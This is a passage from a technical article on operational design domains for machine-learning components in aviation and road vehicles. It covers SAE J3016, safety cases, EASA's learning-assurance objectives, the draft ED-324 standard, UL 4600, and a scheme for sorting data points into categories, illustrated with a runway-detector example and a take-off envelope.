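# Operating domains for machine-learning components: aviation, road vehicles and language models

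## What an operating domain is and what changes when a component is learned

An operating domain is a statement of the conditions or inputs that a system's makers intend it to handle. For an airport shuttle, it may be one fenced-off track. For an aircraft, it includes the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft must fly properly. Every automated system needs an operating domain because, as *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) explains, the limits of its hardware and software prevent it from working in all environments. Its developers must therefore define the conditions in which it works safely and keep it within them.

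Engineers of automated vehicles call this statement the operational design domain, or ODD. Aviation engineers have since adopted the term, and they now write ODDs for individual components, including machine-learning components, as well as for whole systems.

### Where the term comes from

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, first issued J3016 in January 2014. The document sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to which parts of the driving the human does and which the system does. The first version used the phrase "driving mode" for kinds of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) made "operational design domain" (ODD) the preferred term for many of these uses.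 In 2018 the committee advised against using "driving mode" to describe an ODD at all, because it considered the term imprecise and thought it left out many of the conditions that matter.

The most often repeated definition, from SAE International's *J3016* (2018), describes an operational design domain as the operating conditions for which a manufacturer specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, copies the core of that wording. *J3016* has critics, but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the prevalent taxonomy and adds that proposing a clearly better one is far from straightforward.

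One example in the 2018 text is a driverless truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is the port, the specific roads on that route, and daylight. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the same truck on the same road at night is outside its ODD. This is why SAE International insists that a feature has one ODD with many variables, not several ODDs.

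The level of automation alone is a poor guide to how hard a feature was to engineer. Shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4, with no human on call, for decades. A level 3 feature, which may still hand control back to a person, is much harder to build if it must handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads. A proper description of a feature therefore includes both its level and its ODD. Only level 5 has no ODD limits, though its definition makes an exception for conditions that no human driver could manage, such as flooded roads or a white-out snowstorm.

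J3016 imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer that assigns its truck to level 4 within the port is describing its design, but that alone gives no reason to believe the truck is safe there.

### What the domain does in a safety case

That reason has to come from a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) takes its version of this definition from a British defence standard. The ODD specifies the environment. Nobody can argue convincingly that a vehicle is safe in all conditions, but one can perhaps argue that it is safe on a military base, in daylight, below 25 miles per hour. Limiting the claim to the ODD also limits the testing and analysis needed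 to support it.

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a 2020 paper with the same lead author, points out that a safety case confined to the ODD is incomplete until the developer has also ensured that the vehicle will not leave it. The 2025 argument accordingly has two separate goals. The models and assumptions behind the vehicle's decisions must be valid within the ODD, and the vehicle must remain within the ODD while it operates. Guidance from the University of York makes a similar division. The vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping somewhere tolerable. If developers cannot show enough safety within the conditions, they may have to restrict them further. But the vehicle will leave a narrower domain more often, so some of the difficulty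 moves from showing safety within the domain to dealing with departures from it.

How much responsibility the machine has for staying within its ODD depends on the human's role. With ordinary driver assistance, a human decides when to switch the feature on or off. At level 3, the system has to detect that it is about to leave its ODD and ask the human to take over. Without a human, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue, the system must enforce its own operating limits in an open world whose conditions nobody has enumerated. Gyllenhammar and his co-authors concede that a vehicle may sometimes leave its ODD without having predicted the exit, and that some risk of this will always remain. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also asks who or what prevents misuse and intentional abuse, a question that the standard picture of rain and road types does not raise.

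### Why a learned component needs more

Everything so far applies regardless of how engineers built the system. The method begins to matter once part of the system is learned. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that in conventional development engineers specify and program a function's intended behaviour, while in machine learning a statistical algorithm infers that behaviour from data.

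A component that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera might be required to work in visibility down to 600 metres. If programmers wrote it by hand, some part of the code deals with faint edges and low contrast. That code may be wrong, but a reviewer can find it and check whether it meets the requirement. If the component is a neural network, only the training images shape its behaviour, and the requirement changes nothing by itself. If every image shows clear air, nothing in the network's development has determined what it should do in fog, though it will still produce an answer there. Many different functions would fit the clear-air images equally well but give different answers on foggy ones, and training selected one of them without any evidence about fog. That function may still work in fog, since learned components often generalise beyond their examples, but developers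 have to test whether it does because the written requirement is not evidence that it will.

The training data thus replace part of the specification, and the domain statement now guides data collection as well as limiting a claim. Kaakai and colleagues regard this step from domain description to training data set as the major change from how aviation has always specified operating conditions. If an engineer gets the domain wrong, the data will be wrong too, and so will the component's behaviour.

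Some evidence suggests that practice has lagged behind. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview-based case study of perception functions for automated driving, found that assumptions about the operating context went undocumented and that the functions' developers had little part in defining that context. The interviews centre on the difficulties of an automotive supplier, so they show that the gap occurs but not how common it is. Engineers might still find an undocumented assumption in a hand-written function by reading the code, but in a trained network the only trace of it is a kind of image missing from the training data.

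### Three ways to write the domain down

The most familiar way to define a domain is to list attributes of the world, such as motorways, daylight, no snow and speeds under 60. J3016's examples take this form. ISO, the international standards organisation, has since set requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of such attributes, in the part of its *Road Vehicles* series on specifying an ODD. Regulators, drivers and engineers can all read a definition by attributes. But phrases like "fair weather" or "good lane markings" (both from J3016) can be disputed in borderline cases, and an attribute that nobody thought to list goes unrestricted.

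Replacing the words with measured quantities turns the domain into a region of a mathematical space. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give a clean version. Let each operating condition be a point $x$ in a set $X$ of possible values for $n$ parameters, such as altitude, speed and visibility. Let $R_1, \dots, R_r$ be conditions that a point may or may not satisfy. The domain is then

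$$D = \{x \in X : R_1(x), \dots, R_r(x) \text{ all hold}\}.$$

The conditions are necessary because separate ranges are rarely enough. A landing speed that is acceptable in good visibility may not be acceptable in poor visibility, so the permitted region is usually an irregular part of the box defined by the ranges. Once the region is specified, a given situation is either inside or outside it, and one can tell which if the parameters can be measured.

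The operating domain of the runway detector can be defined as a region in the space of parameters, such as visibility, or in the space of images. The detector receives an image made up of a few million pixel values, and countless different images are possible at a visibility of 700 metres. A region in the space of parameters therefore does very little to specify which images are acceptable. A region in the space of images would be precise, but almost impossible for a person to write.

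Attributes and regions do not specify how often things happen. That requires a probability distribution, which "describes the likelihood of different outcomes for a random variable" (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). The relevant one here is the input distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input reaching the component in a stated use. Kaakai and colleagues allow for it by describing an ODD in terms of its parameters, their admissible ranges and, "when relevant", how often values occur over particular time intervals.

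A distribution determines a region, called its support, which is roughly the set of all inputs that can occur. (Strictly, it is the smallest closed set to which the distribution gives probability 1.) A support of more than one point does not determine a distribution, because infinitely many distributions share it. A region therefore leaves out how often each input occurs, as the method of Christensen and colleagues shows. They build a region from operating data after merging repeated records of the same condition. They keep the number of visits as evidence of coverage, but it does not affect the region's shape. A condition that an aircraft met ten thousand times would mark the boundary in the same way as one it met once. This is reasonable for deciding which conditions are inside the region, but useless for deciding which are likely.

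A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution used for development or testing and the one met in service. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the correct output, and notes that the label "out-of-distribution" does not by itself identify which mechanism changed. That paper applies "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" to whole evaluations. People also apply both terms to single inputs, where an out-of-distribution input is one unlike those that some reference distribution produces. The reference has to be named, because a photograph of a runway in fog is out-of-distribution relative to photographs taken on sunny days but ordinary relative to those taken during a winter of landings at a foggy airport.

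### Two airports with the same permitted range

An example with invented numbers shows why the frequencies matter. Two airports use the same runway detector under the same rule, that visibility must be at least 600 metres. The detector misplaces the runway on 1 approach in 10,000 in clear air and on 1 in 100 in fog, defined here as visibility below 1,000 metres. Fog affects 1% of approaches at airport A and 20% at airport B.

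If $p$ is the share of approaches in fog, and $e_{\text{clear}}$ and $e_{\text{fog}}$ are the two error rates, the overall error rate is

$$R = (1-p)\,e_{\text{clear}} + p\,e_{\text{fog}}.$$

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted visibility | 600 m or more | 600 m or more |
| Share of approaches in fog | 1% | 20% |
| Errors in clear air, per 10,000 approaches overall | 0.99 | 0.80 |
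| Errors in fog, per 10,000 approaches overall | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| All errors, per 10,000 approaches | 1.99 | 20.80 |

The component and its permitted range are the same at both airports, but the overall error rate at airport B is more than ten times that at airport A. Suppose the safety case requires no more than 1 error in 1,000 approaches. The error rate at A is about a fifth of that limit, and the rate at B is about twice the limit. (The error rate reaches the limit when one approach in eleven is in fog.) A developer who tested the detector at A and then sold it to B because the permitted ranges match would be making a false claim. Checking visibility would not reveal the problem, because every approach at B is inside the permitted range. The distribution of approaches has shifted, although no single approach need be out-of-distribution relative to A.

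The range alone supports only a worst-case claim, which is that the overall error rate cannot exceed the fog rate of 1 in 100, whatever the weather. This limit holds at both airports, but it is ten times higher than the requirement allows. A developer who assumes nothing about how often each kind of weather occurs would therefore have to reject the detector even at airport A, where it meets the requirement.

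The same problem occurs on a smaller scale within the "fog" category, which covers everything from 600 to 1,000 metres. The detector presumably does worse at 600 than at 950, so if the fog at B is typically thicker than at A, the rate of 1 in 100 is too low for B and the true figure is worse than the table shows. Splitting the domain into finer categories helps, but each category is still an average over the inputs in it. In general, $R$ is the average error rate over the whole input distribution, so it can change when the distribution does. The distribution can vary even at one airport. In a foggy November, conditions at A may be much like those at B.

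Developers therefore need a distribution to estimate an average failure rate. Without one, they have to use a worst case, which is likely to be too pessimistic to be useful. Developers of learned components also state the domain, check that their data cover it, search for conditions that cause failure, and detect inputs outside it during operation. Which of the three definitions (attributes, region or distribution) does each of these steps need, and which of those definitions can anyone write down when the input is text?

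## What aviation guidance and UL 4600 require of a domain definition

A company that wants to put a learned component on an aircraft in Europe has to satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA explains what it expects most fully in a Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). Level 1 AI assists a person, and level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team. At either level, the applicant has to define one operating domain for the whole system and another for the learned component, and then show that the data suit the component's domain.

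### How the guidance comes to bind an applicant

EASA describes the contents of the Concept Paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that they give no assurance of final approval. The objectives are not law, but they become binding when EASA writes them into the documents for a particular certification project. It can do this through a Certification Review Item, which records how EASA and an applicant will settle a point that existing rules handle poorly, or through a special condition, which adds a requirement for a novel feature.

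Applicants had proposed neural networks for systems covered by the specifications for small aeroplanes, which had nothing adequate on explainability or ethical assessment. EASA's three-page special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), addresses this gap by requiring the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in Chapter C of the Concept Paper, which includes the objectives on domains and data. Which objectives apply depends on the type of AI and on how serious a failure would be. The condition cites the first issue of the Concept Paper, from December 2021, so an applicant today needs to know which issue EASA has specified for the applicant's project.

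Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency has already taken this route with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. All three work for aerospace companies, so they describe the process from the applicant's side.

### A domain for the system and a domain for the constituent

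The first definition falls under objective CO-04, which requires a concept of operations. This concept describes how people will use the system and which tasks they and the machine will each perform. It must also define the operational domain (OD), meaning the operating conditions of the whole system, and state any limitations and assumptions. For a landing aid built around the runway detector from the previous section, the OD might cover the kinds of runway, approach paths, permitted visibility, and whether pilots may use the aid at night.

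The second definition concerns the ML constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft industry standard, defines this as a bounded set of one or more learned models plus the data processing they need in order to run. Engineers treat the set as a single entity for assurance, and EASA uses the concept in much the same way. (EUROCAE is the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, which writes technical standards for aviation.)

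Where the engineers draw the constituent's boundary affects what its ODD has to contain. Suppose the constituent includes the code that crops and rescales each camera frame but not the camera. An error in the cropping code is then a fault of the constituent, while a smeared lens affects its input, so the ODD should specify how much smearing the model must handle. An airline describing its landings would be unlikely to list lens smearing as an operating condition.

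Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces them, where applicable, to parameters in the OD. An assessor can then check for gaps. If the OD includes rain but no ODD parameter corresponds to it, the applicant has either overlooked rain or needs to explain why it does not affect the model. For vision systems, EASA allows "semantic" parameters, which describe what an image shows.

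Objective DA-02 covers the requirements on the constituent itself, including those for safety, security, function, interfaces and operation. For operation, EASA asks for monitoring of whether the constituent is within its ODD and for detection of out-of-distribution inputs. An approach in visibility of 550 metres is outside an ODD that starts at 600, but an out-of-distribution check might miss this if the image looks much like the training images. An approach in visibility of 900 metres through a badly smeared lens may be inside the ODD as written and still produce an image unlike any in the training data, which a system that checked only visibility would miss.

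Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to write down quality requirements for the training and test data, such as where the data come from, how people label them, how accurate they are, and how independent the test data are of the training data. The requirements also include completeness and representativeness, the two properties that connect the data to the domain. Completeness means that the data include every relevant part of the domain, and representativeness means that they occur in the same proportions as in operation. Two later objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, cover verification against the ODD.

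The applicant then has to validate all of these requirements under objective DA-07. In aerospace engineering, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, while verification means checking that the product meets them. The applicant therefore has to justify the ODD's list of parameters as correct and complete, as well as collect data that match it. Justifying the list is probably the hardest demand in the group, since an omitted parameter can't be detected from the list or from a data set collected to match it.

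EASA says much less about how to produce these definitions than about the need for them, so an applicant can know exactly which objectives to meet and still have to invent much of the method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its learned part. It describes a key remaining challenge as defining the OD, the constituent's ODD and the neural networks so that an engineer can trace each to the others.

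### Where the domain enters the W-shaped process

Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the design of individual pieces, then up the right side, testing each piece and assembly against the requirements at the same level. EASA keeps this V and adds a second one for learning, making a W. The second V starts from the requirements for the ML constituent and covers preparing data, training a model, verifying it, installing it on the aircraft's hardware, and verifying it again there.

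The agency calls the work in the added V "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's full definition, which covers the planned actions that give adequate confidence that the applicant has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting constituent must generalise, be robust and meet its requirements at a stated level of performance.

The second V relies so heavily on data partly because an older measure of thoroughness doesn't work for neural networks. Testers of safety-critical software record which parts of the code their tests have exercised, and keep testing if any part remains unexercised. In a neural network, every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway in sunshine would do so without testing how the network performs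 in fog. Testers need to measure completeness against something else, and the natural candidate is the set of conditions in the ODD.

The ODD therefore comes up several times in the W. The applicant uses it when deciding what data to collect and when choosing the independent data for measuring performance. Objective LM-04 also requires quantified bounds on how well the model generalises. Later, when engineers move the model from the training computers to the much smaller ones on the aircraft, they have to show that the conversion has not degraded it. If they change the aircraft's computing hardware after approval, they have to analyse which of these objectives they must meet again.

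### What the agency will not yet accept

EASA initially accepts only models that developers train offline by supervised learning, that is, from examples with known correct answers. The model on the aircraft does not learn in service. This considerably simplifies the domain definition, because there is only one model and one body of data to compare with one ODD. However, the model cannot adapt when conditions change, so the operator has to notice a shift in the weather or in the mix of airports, and the developer has to deal with it.

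Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, is outside Issue 02's main scope. It would make the domain harder to check, because the system's actions partly determine which situations it encounters. Issue 02 also leaves language models outside its technical scope, though it mentions them as a form of hybrid AI. In June, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and level 3 applications, where the human may be remote or absent. The agency took comments until August 12, 2026.

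Engineers assign each item of hardware or software a development assurance level from A to E, with A for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. EASA will at first accept no ML constituent that contains items at level A or B. It also does not reduce the rigour it requires merely because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system. If misplacing a runway could lead to a fatal accident and no pilot or second system would catch the error, the safety analysis would normally put the detector at level A or B. EASA would then not approve it under the initial policy, however carefully the applicant defined its domain.

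### The proposed European rules

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules, partly because of the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that these requirements carry over into aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, uses Issue 02 as the basis for the rules. Under these terms, a general framework comes first, then the material explaining how to comply, and then changes to the regulations for particular areas such as airworthiness, air traffic management and aerodromes.

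EASA published the general framework as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on November 10, 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation. EASA presents it as "detailed specifications" that respond to the Act's requirements. The group that helped draft it included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

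The domain requirements appear to remain similar to those in Issue 02. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects, next to classification and risk assessment. The Act also supports similar requirements because its article on data, much like the Concept Paper, covers both the proportions of the data and the conditions they represent. It requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the geographical, contextual or functional setting in which people will use the system. The wording may still differ, so an applicant who has built evidence around DA-03 or DA-04 would need to compare the proposal with Issue 02 objective by objective.

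The consultation ran for three months and closed in February 2026, but its outcome is still open. In September, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, with no final text, in an overview of its AI work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. By the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one proposal for the year, on aerodromes. The September overview does not mention a second AI proposal either, so it had probably not appeared by then. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules this phase of the work for 2024 to 2027, so the agency still has some time. For now, applicants still meet the domain requirements through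 their own project documents.

### ED-324, the missing industry standard

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards to detail how to comply with their rules. EUROCAE and SAE International are developing the standard for machine learning together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Their joint committee started in 2019 and has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but has not yet finished the standard.

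According to its slides of August 2025, the committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. SAE International had already held a first ballot, which produced about 1,800 comments, and planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. The document was not published in June as planned. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The document's title has also changed from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" to "considerations" for systems "implemented with Machine Learning", which better matches what the draft covers.

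Its scope is close to EASA's initial policy. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to assurance level C. The committee plans to cover other techniques in a second issue and expects a separate report on reinforcement learning in mid-2027. The first issue also excludes information security, so it gives no guidance on people who deliberately feed the system bad inputs.

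ED-324 is still a draft, so its definition of a domain is not settled, but the 2023 paper on ODDs from the previous section gives a good indication. That paper adds frequencies to parameters and ranges when the frequencies are relevant. Its first author, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, chairs EUROCAE's working group with a colleague from Airbus, and he and his co-authors intended the approach as a cornerstone of the standard. If the approach remains after the ballots, ED-324 will explicitly include frequencies in the domain definition, but only in some cases and in addition to the ranges.

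### The American route through single projects

EASA wrote general objectives before approving applications, while the FAA wants to learn from applications before it writes general rules. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and starts with learned AI in low-criticality functions. The roadmap offers principles but no general rule for defining an ODD.

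The FAA has, however, considered an ODD in a specific case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a fuel-efficient or otherwise favourable cruising altitude to pilots, in place of a heavier computation. It chose this function partly because the risk was low, since the network only advises the pilot and the software is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and ODD, the origin and preparation of the training data, and test results. They then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to address novel questions in a single project.

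An ODD thus formed part of an agreement with the FAA, although no general rule called for one. It is thin evidence about what the FAA would want for a harder case. The inputs to an altitude advisory are mostly numbers with known physical limits, so their domain is much easier to write down than that of camera images. (One of the three authors who describe the project works for Collins.)

### UL 4600 and the safety case

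The closest counterpart to these documents for road vehicles is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. UL, an American safety-standards organisation, published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. Koopman was its principal author. The standard is voluntary, so it applies only where a company adopts it or a contract or regulator requires it. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and does not prescribe a particular design or a numerical pass mark.

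UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case for the whole vehicle. The standard's clauses set out the subjects this argument must cover, and most clauses include a list of prompts. Some prompts are mandatory, some may be skipped only if they cannot apply to the vehicle, some may be omitted with a stated reason, and the rest are suggestions. Someone independent of the developer's team then assesses the safety case.

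The developer has to define the ODD and argue that the definition covers the aspects of the environment that matter. These include weather, road layout and the habits of other road users, which differ between cities. The developer must also explain how the vehicle will detect that it has left the ODD, for example because of sudden fog or overnight roadworks, and what it will do then. For learned components, the argument must also address the training data, including gaps in their coverage of the ODD, and the independence of the test data.

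UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case are true in use. Suppose a developer has argued that pedestrians almost never appear on a motorway. If the fleet then encounters one every week, the developer has to revisit the argument, even if no vehicle has hit anybody.

UL 4600 differs from EASA's approach in how it treats gaps, such as missing training data. Suppose a vehicle's ODD includes fog, but its camera has had no training on fog. Under objectives like EASA's, the constituent fails its data requirements, and the applicant has to collect foggy images or remove fog from the ODD. Under UL 4600, the developer could argue that radar detects obstacles well enough in fog for the vehicle as a whole to be safe, and an assessor would have to judge that argument. This gives engineers more freedom to use a good solution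 that nobody foresaw, but a persuasive safety case could also get a bad solution accepted.

EASA's list is more predictable for the applicant and easier to audit, but the agency had to think of each objective in advance. In practice the two forms overlap, because UL 4600's prompts are in effect a very long list, and EASA's objective DA-07 calls for reasons that would fit well into a safety case.

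### Have data distributions replaced conditions in the world?

The definitions themselves have not moved from attributes to distributions, although people sometimes describe the whole development that way, with some truth. In their account, road-vehicle engineers defined domains by features of the world, such as daylight and motorways, and the documents for learned components now define them by the distribution of the data.

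In September 2026, EASA proposed questions for other authorities to ask applicants. An authority should ask about the conditions of use, including the boundaries of the intended operational domain and what users should not do with the system. It should also ask about proportions in the data, including whether the data sets are representative and how the operator will detect drift after deployment. The questions about data supplement the written conditions, which a pilot or an airline still needs to decide whether it may use the system tonight, since a distribution over images would not help with that decision.

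| Document | Standing in October 2026 | What counts as the domain definition | Where distributions come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, binding through project documents | Conditions for the system, refined into parameters and ranges for the ML constituent | Representative data, detection of out-of-distribution inputs, bounds on generalisation |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | An operational domain, apparently as in Issue 02 | Representative data, as the AI Act requires |
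| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Probably parameters and ranges, with frequencies when relevant | Possibly in the definition itself, and in performance thresholds |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Agreed for one function | Conditions in which the network should operate | Training data and test results |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Features of the environment, including other road users | Coverage by training data, indicators measured in service |

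Only ED-324 may put frequencies into the definition. The other documents define the domain as a list of attributes or a region of parameter values, and the distribution enters through the evidence. The evidence then depends on something the definition omits, because data can be representative only of a particular operation, and the ranges in an ODD do not determine which one.

A developer who tested the detector on images that matched the mix of conditions at airport A from the previous section would probably have evidence for approval, but one who matched the mix at the foggier airport B would not, although both test sets represent real airports.

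Neither CO-04 nor DA-03 plainly requires the applicant to state how much fog it expects, but the applicant could still record the expected share among the assumptions in the concept of operations. An operator at airport B would then see that its approaches violate an assumption behind the approval, even though each one is within the visibility limit.

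## Specifying the domain of a learned aviation component

EASA's objectives require an applicant to write two domain definitions but give little guidance on how to do so. Kaakai and colleagues partly fill this gap by setting out what the definition for a learned component should contain and sorting the data the component may encounter into categories. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have since proposed a format for the definition and tried it on a collision-avoidance system.

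### From the aircraft down to the model

According to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), the draft of ARP6983 describes a top-down procedure. Engineers develop the ML constituent's domain from the system's domain and other requirements, and then develop the data set from the constituent's domain.

Kaakai and colleagues begin by capturing the OD of the whole system, grouping its parameters under three headings. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, rain and dust, describe the world outside the aircraft. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working with worn or failed parts. For the runway detector, a health parameter might specify whether it has to cope with a partly failed camera, a requirement that a list of weather and runway types would leave out.

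Next, the engineers allocate part of the OD to the constituent. For example, a runway detector that pilots use only on approach does not need to cover cruising flight. Kaakai and colleagues define an ODD as the part of the OD allocated to a given layer of the design, so the subsystem, the constituent and each model inside the constituent each have their own ODD.

The model's ODD is often smaller than the constituent's because the developer has too little data for some conditions or the model performs poorly in them. EASA accepts a narrower range when the reason is poor performance. In exceptional cases, it accepts a range wider than the OD's if the extra data improve the model. For instance, a detector that must work down to 600 metres of visibility could train on images taken at 500 metres.

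EASA suggests that engineers could stop refining the domain once the model or constituent meets certain performance requirements. The domain then depends partly on which conditions the model turned out to handle. A developer whose detector fails at dusk can remove dusk from the model's domain and meet the requirements. The aircraft will still land at dusk if the OD allows it, so another part of the system has to cover those landings.

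The engineers also add parameters that come from the sensors. EASA's examples for a camera are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Many of these have no counterpart in the OD, which is why DA-03 calls for tracing only "when applicable". Others do have one, but converting between the two is difficult. "Light rain" in the OD has to become a range of blur and contrast, and the same rain produces different images at noon and at dusk. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that refines a landing system's domain into image characteristics in this way. It also raises an objection to the whole procedure, which is that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the domain well, yet the procedure requires them to specify it.

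Finally, they record the permitted range of each parameter, any dependencies between parameters and, where relevant, how often values occur. Objective DA-03 mentions only parameters, but the glossary of EASA's Concept Paper defines an ODD as a set of parameters together with the "range and distribution" within which the constituent should operate, so the agency's written definition already includes frequencies.

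### A take-off envelope in numbers

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the flight envelope of an imaginary aircraft, described by altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the local speed of sound). They suppose that a learned subsystem operates only during take-off, so its constituent needs only the bottom part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

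The developers have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so they start the model's domain at 0 feet but leave the constituent's domain unchanged.

Then the aircraft enters service, and heavy cargo versions often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the developers always meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the specification is right and operators should not use the function on them. Otherwise, the developers missed a requirement, and the constituent's actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5.

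| Domain | Mach number | Altitude | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | Too few take-offs below sea level in the data |
| Constituent, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Heavy cargo aircraft take off faster |

Kaakai and colleagues draw each of these domains as an irregular pentagon, not as the full rectangle defined by the speed and altitude ranges. The point at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but it represents an aircraft standing on a runway, and no airport has a runway that high. To exclude this point, the specification must include a condition that links speed to altitude.

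### Sorting the data into categories

Kaakai and colleagues then define categories for single data points. Nominal data are correct and lie in the interior of the domain. An edge case has one parameter at its limit. A corner case has several parameters at their limits at once, and it is feasible if the component must handle it and infeasible otherwise. An outlier lies outside the domain. An inlier appears to lie inside the domain only because of a data-handling error. Novelty data lie inside the domain as written but should lie outside it, because the description lacks a parameter.

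A point's category depends on the domain, and many points fall into one category in the model's domain and another in the domain of the constituent that contains the model.

| Point | For the constituent, as specified | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.225, 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Nominal | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Edge case | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Feasible corner case | Outlier |
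| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier (a feasible corner case as operated) | Outlier |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| Mach 0.35, 20,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier |
| The same point, recorded as 2,000 ft | Inlier | Inlier |
| Mach 0.3, 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty |

An inlier is a faulty value that falls within the expected range. For example, a record at 20,000 feet is an outlier in take-off data, but if a scaling error drops a zero, it looks like an ordinary take-off at 2,000 feet. The component may then produce a control setting at 2,000 feet that would suit an aircraft at 20,000 feet. Range checks cannot find the error because 2,000 feet is a plausible altitude for a take-off.

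Kaakai and colleagues define edge and corner cases slightly inconsistently. They first define a corner case as a point where "at least one" parameter is at an extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case too. But they then state that the categories do not overlap for a given domain, and they describe infeasible corner cases as having two or more parameters at their extremes. Their examples also fit "two or more", which is almost certainly what they meant and is the meaning used here.

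Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as a value at the limit of a parameter's range, while the glossary in EASA's Concept Paper defines it by rarity. For EASA, an edge case is a situation that rarely occurs on one parameter, and a corner case is rare on at least two. Applying EASA's definition therefore requires a distribution of the parameter values. The two definitions can pick out entirely different data. Every take-off starts from a standstill, so Mach 0 is at the limit of its range but is also one of the most common values, which makes it an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues but not for EASA. At an airport that usually has either clear air or thick fog, a visibility of three kilometres is rare but well within the range, so it would be an edge case only for EASA. An applicant who reports that a model passed its tests on edge cases therefore has to state which definition the tests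 used.

### From categories to requirements and tasks

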